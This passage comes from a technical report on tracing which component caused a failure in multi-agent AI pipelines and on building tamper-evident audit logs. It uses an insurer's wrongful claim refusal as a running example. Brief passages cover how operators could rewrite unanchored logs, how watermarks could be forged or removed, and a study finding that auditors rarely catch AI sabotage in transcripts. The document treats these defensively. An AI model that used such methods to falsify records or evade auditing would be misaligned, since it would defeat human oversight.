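which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts, and the component that made it is responsible.

Which mistake counts as decisive depends largely on how the later steps adjust once a mistake is corrected. Zhang and colleagues assume that these steps adjust "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first real mistake decisive in almost every run, because everything after it would go right. The people who labelled their data used a looser standard and looked for the most serious mistake.

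*Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduced a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. Under this rule, the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. An early mistake doesn't count as the decisive step if a later component is still supposed to catch it. If that component misses the mistake, it is responsible for the failure.

The two rules can name different culprits for the refused claim. Suppose the insurer has a second language model that compares every letter with the original claim form before the letter goes out. Tuesday's run then has five steps:

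1. The document reader turns "burst pipe" into "water leak".
2. The retriever returns three clauses.
3. The risk scorer returns 0.82.
4. The language model writes a refusal.
5. The checker compares the refusal with the form and passes it.

If correcting the first step would have led to a payment, the reader is responsible under the first definition. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker is responsible, because the insurer could still have stopped the letter until step 5. An insurer that follows the first verdict will look for a better reader, while one that follows the second will improve the checker, which might also catch other components' mistakes. Both repairs make sense, but who owes the policyholder compensation is a legal question that neither verdict settles.

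The answer also depends on the checker's input. If the orchestrator gave the checker only the letter and the reader's fields, the checker could not have detected the mistake, and TraceElephant's rule would probably point back to the reader.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs in which 127 systems of language-model agents tried to answer questions that mostly required web research. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems automatically, one for each question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is hand-built, and its runs can last 130 steps.

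Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They had to visit the websites themselves to find out whether a browsing agent had overlooked something. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues next tried to automate the work with GPT-4o. They gave it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it identified a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. It identified the component most accurately when given the whole log (53.5%) and the step most accurately when shown one step at a time (14.2%). Random guessing, averaged the same way, would score about 21% and 12%, so GPT-4o helped somewhat with finding the component but hardly at all with finding the step.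 On the longest runs, step accuracy fell close to zero.

The results were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often across Magentic-One's runs. An insurer with several hundred wrongful refusals might therefore learn which component to repair first, even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong. The methods would still not give a policyholder a reliable explanation of a single refusal.

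### What a full trace adds

The logs in Who&When contain only the components' outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* re-examined them and found that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, or about 39, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. Some of the benchmark's official answers are therefore probably guesses, and a method that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

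TraceElephant, from April 2026, was meant to fix this. Its 220 failed runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and its planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. The researchers placed a program between each system and its language model to copy every request and reply. The traces also include metadata, such as the components' instructions, their tools and the system's design.

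Even with all this, people found the task hard. Before three experts discussed their labels, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for the agreement expected by chance) was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Accuracy on this benchmark means agreement with the labels the experts settled on afterwards, so some of the uncertainty in those labels carries over to it.

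The researchers then removed parts of the record to see how much each part mattered. GPT-4o did the diagnosis in every case. It could look up individual steps, and it had the right answer to the task or the results of the software tests.

| What GPT-4o could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata, no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, no metadata | 57% | 23% |
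| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's main result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is a relative gain. Accuracy rises from 17% with outputs only to 30% with full traces, an increase of 13 percentage points. An engineer with full traces would still identify the wrong step in about 70 of 100 failed runs.

Replay added less, locating the right step in about seven more of the 220 runs. GPT-4o first proposed up to three suspect steps. The software then reran the system up to each one, changed the input to steer the component away from the suspected mistake, and monitored the next three steps. The researchers stopped after three steps because many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step often didn't make the run succeed. Their replays therefore don't test whether a correction turns failure into success,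 which the definition from Zhang and colleagues requires.

When GPT-4o had the full trace but not the right answer to the task, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the component and 26.1% for identifying the step. An auditor of the refused claim would have the right answer, because by then the pipe is known to have burst.

The timing of the mistake also mattered in one of the systems, Magentic-One. GPT-4o found the decisive step 52% of the time when it came in the last third of the benchmark's range, but only 8% of the time when it came in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when the log is full of other things that look wrong. The reader's mistake on Tuesday also came early, but five steps are much easier to search than fifty.

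### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, are considerably better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five of them on Who&When's output-only transcripts. The best step accuracy was 52.38% on the short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.29% on the long ones (Claude Opus 4.8), compared with GPT-4o's best scores of 25.5% and 8.8% in the original tests. Claude Opus 5 named the right component in 82% of the long runs.

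The test sets seem to have been small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but all the percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If those sizes are right, 39.29% is 11 runs out of 28, and the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 58%. A sample this small is enough to show progress since GPT-4o, but not to rank the new models against each other. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the new models with full traces, which might improve their results further.

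The same study asked whether models encode more about a failure than they put into their answers. Zheng and colleagues examined seven small open-weight models, with up to seven billion parameters, while the models read the transcripts. These models were doing the diagnosis, so the method doesn't require access to the activations of the system that failed. It works like this:

1. The model reads a failed run, and the researchers save its activations at the end of each step.
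2. They train a probe on runs with known answers to distinguish the decisive step from all the others.
3. The probe scores every step of a new run, and the highest score is its verdict.

When asked directly with the researchers' best prompt, Qwen 7B identified the right step in 14% of the short runs and 7% of the long ones. The probe on the same model identified it in 48% of the short runs and 29% of the long ones. Zheng and colleagues call this difference the "knows-but-won't-say gap".

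The researchers also closed part of the gap. Language models contain attention heads, which draw information from earlier in the text, and some of these heads concentrated on the right step even when the model named a different one. The researchers used a vote across those heads to pick a step, then steered the heads that shape the answer towards that step. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy on the short runs from 14% to 30%.

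"Knows" may be too strong a word. The probe learned from labelled examples, which the prompted models didn't have, and it may partly have learned patterns specific to the benchmark, such as which agents tend to fail or how early. The probe on the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, still reached 37%, so a fairly simple pattern could account for much of the result. An insurer might still find such a probe useful, but it would first need a set of its own failed runs with known causes.

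### Following an error through a graph

A log lists steps in the order they happened, but an error spreads through whichever later steps use the faulty information. Several recent methods therefore turn the log into a graph of these dependencies before looking for a culprit. CHIEF, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, is one of them. A language model does most of the work:

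1. It divides the run into subtasks. For each agent in a subtask, it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and got back. It then links the steps where one used another's output.
2. It writes down what a good result for each subtask would have looked like, including the evidence the agents should have checked. Working backwards from the end of the run, it marks the subtasks, agents and steps that fall short.
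3. It asks whether each marked step received good information and spoiled it, or received bad information and passed it on. It drops mistakes that a later step put right.

For the refused claim, the graph would link the letter's "slow leak" to the words "water leak" in the prompt, and link those words to the reader's output. If the record included the claim form, CHIEF could show that the reader received the right words and returned the wrong ones. Without the form, it couldn't show whether the reader or the policyholder had introduced the error.

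Wang and colleagues tested CHIEF on Who&When, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and supplying the right answer to each task. CHIEF found the right component in 77.59% of the long runs and the right step in 29.31%. On the short runs, it found the right component in 76.80% and the right step in 52.00%. Without the answers, step accuracy fell to 45.60% on the short runs and didn't change on the long ones.

CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per long run, two and a half times as many as giving a model the whole log. Another method, FAMAS, repeats each failed task many times and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure. It found the right step in 41% of the long runs, but used about 432,000 tokens on each. An insurer might accept using that many tokens on a disputed claim, provided that it can still run the system as it was when the failure happened.

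*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer graph method that also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Without the right answer, its step accuracy was 32.76% on the long runs and 50.00% on the short ones. Its 3.45-point improvement over CHIEF on the long runs is a difference of only two of the 58 long runs.

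Recent models that only read the transcript score in the same range as these graph methods. The studies used different models and seemingly different selections of runs, so it isn't clear how much the graphs would add to a current model. The graphs do give an auditor specific links to check, such as the one between the reader's output and the prompt. Checking them matters because a language model drew the graph and may have invented some of the links.

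### Marking text so that its author can be traced

All these methods need at least a log of which component produced each output. If the insurer has only a finished document that several models helped to write, an auditor must first work out which model wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* proposes doing this with implicit execution tracing, in which each component leaves a hidden statistical mark in its text.

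Under this method, each component has its own secret key. The key and the last few tokens together determine tiny increases and decreases in the language model's scores for possible next tokens, so the component picks some tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader won't notice, and in *When Only the Final Text Survives* the marks made no significant difference to accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

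An auditor who holds all the keys can later slide a window along the text and measure how well the tokens in the window fit each component's pattern. The component whose pattern fits best probably produced those tokens. A sudden switch in which component fits best suggests that one component took over from another.

In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent without using any log. GPT-5-mini, which could use only the wording, correctly assigned at most about 32%.

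The researchers also removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts, used the marks to restore them, and asked a model which agent had caused the failure, using three prompting methods. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the marks. Both ranges are below the 29% that Zhang and colleagues gave for random guessing on what appear to be the same transcripts. With the original names in place, the same prompting methods scored 35% to 54%. So although the marks are good evidence of which agent wrote a passage, they are so far poor evidence of which one caused a failure.

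The main restriction is that someone must set up the marks before the run, because they can't be added to finished text. Every company whose model contributes text also has to cooperate, since the marking happens while the model chooses its words. A trusted auditor has to keep the list of keys. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. The method also assumes that no one is trying to remove or forge a mark, so a company that wanted to shift the blame might be able to defeat it.

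The method would add little in the insurance case, because a single, known language model wrote the whole letter. The risk scorer's 0.82 is a number and can't carry a mark of this kind, and the retriever copies clauses that people wrote. The method would be more useful for a long damage assessment that three companies' models had drafted in turn. Nian and colleagues include it in their survey of ways to audit agents, but warn that such recovery is no substitute for good logging.

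### The Uber crash

Investigators can learn much more when a system has recorded what its parts produced. On March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced how the software's classification of her changed in the seconds before the crash.

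The car's software was modular. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it classified each object using data from lidar, a laser sensor, then used the classification to estimate the object's path and intention. A wrong label could therefore produce a wrong prediction even if the prediction software worked as intended.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that this was because the software couldn't classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. Instead, the software alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". Whenever it labelled her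 a vehicle or a bicycle, it assumed she was travelling in the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car.

According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change of label also reset the tracking, so the software lost the earlier positions that would have shown Herzberg moving into the car's path. The article and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) describe the last moments before the crash.

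| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg |
| The next four seconds or so | The label keeps changing, and each change resets the tracking |
| 1.5 seconds | She is partly in the car's lane. The software treats her as stationary and plans to swerve around her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identifies a bicycle in the car's path and drops the plan. It is too late to brake |
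| 0.2 seconds | The system warns the operator that it has begun to slow down |

If investigators had only had a record of the car's final movements, they might have concluded that its sensors had missed the pedestrian. The recorded detections rule that out, and the sequence of labels suggests that the fault lay in how the software classified her and in how its prediction depended on that classification. But to learn why the label "pedestrian" never appeared, investigators also had to know how Uber had designed the software.

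Uber later changed the system extensively and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reports. This comparison is close to the test in the formal definition, but the estimate came from Uber itself. It suggests that better software would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which of the many changes was decisive.

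The two definitions also give different answers here. Under the earliest-correction rule, the decisive step was probably one of the first wrong labels. Under TraceElephant's rule, the failure lies with the human operator, who was supposed to take over when the software failed but was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB likewise gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

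### When several things went wrong

Other safeguards besides the operator also failed. According to Fortune, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and the testing unit had no formal safety plan. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which was incompatible with its system. A second operator or a working emergency brake might have saved Herzberg even with the same faulty labels. Searching the car's log for one decisive step would not reveal either decision, because Uber made both months before the log began.

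Joint causes also occur within a single run. Zhang and colleagues found that several agents had made mistakes in many of the Who&When runs, and that people could sometimes reasonably disagree about which mistake was the most serious. The rule of choosing the earliest mistake gives a definite but sometimes arbitrary answer.

Suppose the document reader and the risk scorer were both wrong on Tuesday, and the language model refuses a claim only when the form says "water leak" and the score is above 0.8. Correcting either mistake would have led to a payment. The reader is responsible under the earliest-correction rule only because the orchestrator called it first. If the orchestrator had called the scorer first, the scorer would be responsible, even though the mistakes and the resulting letter would have been the same.

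Now suppose either mistake is enough to cause a refusal. If an auditor replays the run with only the reader's output corrected, the system still refuses because the score is too high. It also refuses if the auditor corrects only the score. Testing one correction at a time would make both components seem faultless, so the auditor has to correct them together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from 2⁴ = 16 for four suspected faults to 1,024 for ten, and each combination needs several replays because a language model makes random choices.

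There may also be no mistake, as when an accurate risk score and a sensible prompt together lead the system to reject a valid claim. If every component did what its designers asked, no step obviously meets either definition.

In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) think that failures in multi-agent systems typically build up from small missteps and poor coordination, with no clear origin. They add that replay can give unstable verdicts, because changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and hand-offs. But their method, like most of its competitors, returns one agent and one step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether CHIEF works when many minor deviations cause a failure.

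Nian and colleagues suggest that when an outcome arises from joint behaviour, an auditor should recover all the interactions that produced it, which may form a network rather than a chain. For the refused claim, the auditor could list the reader's error, the risk score and the checker's oversight, correct them alone and in combination, and report how often the system still refuses the claim. The insurer could then choose the cheapest repair that works, which might not be in the component that went wrong first.

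## What must a record contain, and what makes it trustworthy?

The insurer has trouble tracing the wrongful refusal mostly because of what it didn't record on Tuesday. Storing more won't necessarily fix that. An insurer that keeps every prompt might still be unable to show that a person approved a letter, and an auditor has little reason to trust a log that the insurer could have edited after the complaint.

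### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues derive the requirements for a record from the verdict an auditor has to reach. A complete verdict identifies an action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is, and each part adds its own requirement for the record.

The auditor must be able to recover the actions from the log. Assessing this requires two measures, because a log can list every action and still contain little about any of them. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary details recorded for each logged action. Suppose the insurer logs all four component calls on Tuesday, and reconstructing a call requires the component's name, the time, the input and the output. If the log holds only names and times, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 50%.

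The record must also cover the whole run, including unsuccessful attempts. Suppose the language model drafted a letter approving the claim, a safeguard blocked it because the risk score was above 0.8, and the model then wrote a refusal. An auditor who sees only the refusal will look for the fault in the model instead of the safeguard. Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely show retries, approvals and hand-offs as distinct phases. A system may have to mark the start and end of each phase so that an auditor can tell a skipped approval from one that happened but wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues leave that problem open.

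Next, the record must be enough to decide whether the system followed its rules. Nian and colleagues limit this condition to rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A program can't check "don't refuse valid claims", because someone has to find out whether a claim is valid, for example whether a pipe really burst.

Attribution requires linking each action back to whoever requested it, for example from the risk scorer to the orchestrator and then to the claims handler who opened the case. Systems often record this chain of requests less reliably than they record which component acted.

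The last condition is integrity, meaning protection against later changes. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels: no protection, an append-only log in which nobody can delete or reorder entries, a hash-chained log, and a signed log. The other conditions depend on this one, since a falsified record could appear to meet them all. Signing an old log doesn't help much, because someone could have changed it before it was signed.

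The case that all five are necessary is fairly strong, because each can fail while the others hold. It is less clear that they are sufficient. Nian and colleagues do not formally prove it and don't know how much coverage or fidelity a given system needs.

### One missing field

Suppose the insurer has a rule that refusals need prior human approval. To check Tuesday's letter, an auditor has to know whether a person approved it, when they did, and when the insurer sent it. Tuesday's log might contain 10,000 entries, with every prompt, clause and score, but no field for approvals. The auditor then can't tell whether the insurer followed the rule, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

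Nian and colleagues state the general result that if any field a rule requires is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the system logged.

The paper acknowledges that this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". What the auditor requires can also depend on what happened. For instance, if nobody approved the letter, there is no approval time to find. The result is still useful in practice, because it means engineers should start with the rules they will have to prove they followed and then work out which fields to record.

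| What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A claims handler approved this letter at 10:02, and the mail server sent it at 10:15 | Comply |
| The mail server sent it at 10:15, and a complete approvals log contains only an approval at 10:40 | Violate |
| The mail server sent it, and a complete approvals log contains no approval | Violate |
| A handler approved it, but the entry has no time | Undecidable |
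| The mail server sent it, but Tuesday's approvals log is lost | Undecidable |

A missing approval therefore proves a violation only if the approvals log is complete. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up to the work of Nian and colleagues. They also consider broader claims, such as "a person approves every refusal". One well-documented exception contradicts this claim, even if many other records are missing. To support it, an auditor has to match every recorded refusal with an approval and rule out unrecorded refusals.

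Zhao and colleagues want an organisation to settle four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. Otherwise, "a person approves every refusal" could include a handler who approves 50 letters in a batch, or one who clicks "OK" before the model has finished writing.

In their example, an agent emails documents. A user clicked to confirm one email in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions had no approval for it. They count this as a violation of the firm's policy, which required an approved permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The insurer could similarly store a fingerprint of the exact letter with each approval. Even then, the record couldn't show whether the handler had read the letter.

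### Recording at the gateway

A component that keeps no records still receives an input and returns an output. The insurer can record both at the orchestrator or at a gateway, a program that sits between agents and the tools or other agents they call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends gateways partly because they work without changes to the agents. Without any work by the vendor, the gateway could save the claimant's data sent to the risk scorer and the 0.82 it returns, which the tracing library would omit by default.

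The gateway can also give each run an identifier when the claim arrives and send it with every call, like the trace context for Model Context Protocol tools, so the insurer and the vendor can match their records in a dispute. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that an exact shared identifier can establish that two records belong together, while other ways of linking them are weaker. For example, two records of calls made in the same second may describe one event or two. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* points out that a web standard, W3C Trace Context, already defines how services pass such identifiers to each other.

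A run identifier may not show who authorized a component's action. Suppose a claims handler asks an agent to settle some water claims while the fraud team asks the same agent to look for suspicious ones. Both jobs call the scorer and read the same customer files. Even if the log lists every call correctly, there could be several ways to divide the calls between the two jobs. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs and traces aren't enough, in general, to determine which job each call belongs to. Their gateway attaches a separate identifier for the delegated job to each call and records when one agent passes part of the job to another.

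Nian and colleagues use a gateway called Aegis to argue that this kind of recording is practical. Aegis intercepts a tool call before it runs, scans its text for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. If the insurer set Aegis to hold every refusal, it could both enforce the approval rule and produce evidence that the rule was followed.

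Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

These test samples are small. By the formula for unseen failures, a system that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 48 in a row. If the 1.2% false alarm rate held, an insurer with 200,000 claims a year and four calls per claim would get about 9,600 false alarms a year. The attacks were also a curated set. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tools. They haven't shown a complete audit of a real system, and Aegis doesn't capture the full chain of requests behind an action.

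No gateway can record what happens inside a component. The insurer would know what data went into the scorer but not which fact raised the score, and it couldn't read any encrypted reasoning that passed through the gateway. If the vendor's scorer consulted a credit agency, the insurer's gateway wouldn't record that call either. Tallam also states explicitly that an architecture for controlling agents' actions doesn't govern the behaviour of the model behind them.

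International guidance that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore divides the logging work among companies. Developers of agents should build software that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and should let users inspect what it did. Companies that deploy agents should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and monitor them. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestrator should keep the audit trail coherent across companies.

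Under this division, the insurer would have to do most of the work, because it deploys the system and runs the orchestrator. The guidance is sensible, but it isn't law, and it doesn't give the insurer access to reasoning that a supplier withholds.

### Hash chains

Even a complete gateway log is weak evidence if the insurer can edit it without being noticed. The usual protection starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

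In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose Tuesday's log has five entries, one for each of the four component outputs and one for sending the letter. After the complaint, someone at the insurer changes the score in entry 3 from 0.82 to 0.42.

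An auditor recomputes the hashes from the beginning. Entries 1 and 2 still match, but the altered entry 3 doesn't match the stored *h*₃. The person who altered it could replace *h*₃ with a correct hash, but then entry 4 fails, because its stored hash covers the old *h*₃. Replacing *h*₄ makes entry 5 fail for the same reason. If the person replaces *h*₃, *h*₄ and *h*₅, the chain passes every check.

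The insurer can therefore rebuild the chain whenever it holds the only copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports about 48 microseconds per entry for its own recorder. At that rate, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute.

The rebuilt chain ends in a different hash. If the insurer had sent *h*₅ to a regulator on Tuesday evening, the regulator could detect the fraud by comparing the two values. Storing a hash outside the operator's control is called anchoring. Without an anchor, nobody can detect a complete rewrite. *aiAuthZ* (2026) states the same limitation for its own hash-chained log.

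The insurer's own signature wouldn't help, because the insurer could sign the rebuilt chain too. Nian and colleagues rate the signed records from Aegis at their highest level of integrity, which seems generous if the operator controls the signing key. An outside timestamping service could sign the hash instead, or the insurer could publish the hash in a transparency log, a public list that entries can only be added to.

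Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to reveal them. It also did not detect any of the ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows them to different people. Each version is consistent on its own, so the auditor needs an outside anchor to see that one is false. With anchoring, the system detected all ten.

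Their system anchors its hashes on a public blockchain. They estimate that anchoring once every 100 events on one of the cheaper networks costs $2.30 for 100,000 events. With a public blockchain, companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. An insurer and its policyholders would probably both accept a regulator or an established timestamping service, so a blockchain seems unnecessary here.

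Anchoring protects only entries the operator has already anchored. If the insurer sends out a hash every midnight, it can still rewrite Tuesday morning's entries on Tuesday afternoon.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove that one entry is genuine, because the auditor needs every later entry to recompute the final hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. With eight entries, the insurer would build one as follows:

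1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again to get two, and once more to get a single hash, the root.
4. It sends the root to an outsider.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the insurer supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the outsider's copy.

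Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. With this proof, the policyholder could check the record of her own letter without receiving anyone else's claim.

The proof shows that the entry was in the log when the insurer sent out the root, but the entry could still be false.

### Events that nobody recorded

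A hash chain can't detect an event that was never logged. If the orchestrator leaves out its call to the risk scorer, every hash still matches. The hashes also match if the orchestrator logged a false score in the first place.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's software write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

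Omissions can also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a software-repair agent, sometimes rejected a model's reply because it contained several tool calls, and then saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though the logs looked complete. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

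Careful reading often fails to detect altered records. The best AI reader in the study flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones, while human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. In other settings, sabotage can also be hard to detect even with extensive action logs. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human auditors scored an AUROC of about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

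A second record, written by someone else, worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the agent's software and the model, then checked the agent's own log against it for omitted or fabricated entries. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The test used short coding tasks in a controlled environment, so the method might not work as well for a business with several suppliers.

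Zhao and colleagues argue that signatures can't replace a second record. They compare two versions of the same Tuesday. In the first, a person approved every refusal the system sent. In the second, the system also sent one unapproved refusal and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, signatures included, so nobody can tell from the log alone which version happened.

The insurer could use its mail server's list of sent letters as a second record, or the vendor's bill, which may give the number of scoring calls. If the mail server shows 41 refusals and the orchestrator's log shows 40, someone should look for the refusal missing from the log. The team that runs the orchestrator must not control the mail server, or it could edit both records. An event that bypasses both systems would still go unnoticed.

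A crash can also cause an omission. Shaw (2026), *No Decision Without a Record*, tests software that decides whether an agent may use a tool. The software must save each decision to disk before it answers, and if it can't, it gives no decision. Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the log.

Shaw then changed a database setting so that the software could answer before the data was safely on disk. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and the hash chains still passed every check. The safer setting limits speed, but on one laptop a single customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays, which would be plenty for 200,000 claims a year.

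The safer design can also leave a record of an action that never happened. In the 70 runs, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting, and the software recorded another 287 but never delivered them. An auditor who finds "allowed" in such a log still has to check whether the action took place.

### Sealed records

A log good enough for an audit contains much that the insurer's staff and auditors don't normally need to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may include personal data and a model's intermediate reasoning, which makes it attractive to attackers. The insurer can reduce this risk by sealing each entry's contents and opening them only for an audit.

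In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the hash chain and Merkle tree hold fingerprints of the contents along with a few basic facts, such as the time and the tool's name. The contents are in a separate encrypted store, with a different key for each entry. If a refusal is disputed, the insurer might give the auditor five keys out of a million. The auditor can decrypt only those five entries, and then hashes their contents and checks that the results match the fingerprints in the log.

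The software derives the keys for individual entries from a key for the whole batch, so the insurer doesn't have to store a million keys. But anyone who obtained the batch key through a court order could read every entry in the batch. Deleting one entry's key also doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can derive the deleted key again. The auditor also depends on the insurer to keep the encrypted contents, because without them the fingerprint shows only that something once existed.

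A system may also delete records deliberately. The software in *aiAuthZ* clears the contents of old entries when their retention period ends and notes the deletion in the log. The log's hash chain still passes its check because the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents instead of the encrypted contents. An auditor could confirm that the system made a decision two years ago but couldn't read the claim behind it.

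Sealing can be combined with a second record. Under the scheme in *Notarized Agents* (2026), a service that receives a request from an agent signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log. The risk-scoring vendor could issue such receipts without revealing claims to the public. But the scheme works only if the vendor takes part, which an ordinary gateway log does not require.

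### How independent is the auditor?

The insurer also chooses who examines the record, and an auditor can have the same interests or blind spots as the system under review. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The operator reviews itself | Another team in the same organisation | A separate firm that the operator pays | A third party appoints and pays the auditor |
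| What technology they share | The same model family and tools | A different model version, with some shared tools | A different model family, vendor and tools | No shared AI component, and a separate source of data |
| Who could falsify the evidence | The AI system itself | The operator or provider, but not the AI system | Nobody without detection, once an outsider has witnessed the record | Nobody without detection, even before that, because secure hardware produced the record |

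An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its individual grades. Suppose the insurer hires an outside firm that uses another vendor's model and tools but relies on the insurer's unsigned logs. The grades are 2, 2 and 1, so the audit gets a 1. Signing the logs and having an outsider witness them would raise the overall grade to 2, the provisional minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest for high-risk systems. If either side won't disclose which technology it uses, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.

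The concern about shared technology applies to any audit that uses AI, including one where the insurer hires several AI auditors to check each other. If the misses of any two auditors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* auditors are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges. Those judges were rating text, so the figure may be different for audits, but it suggests that buying models from different companies isn't enough to make their mistakes independent.

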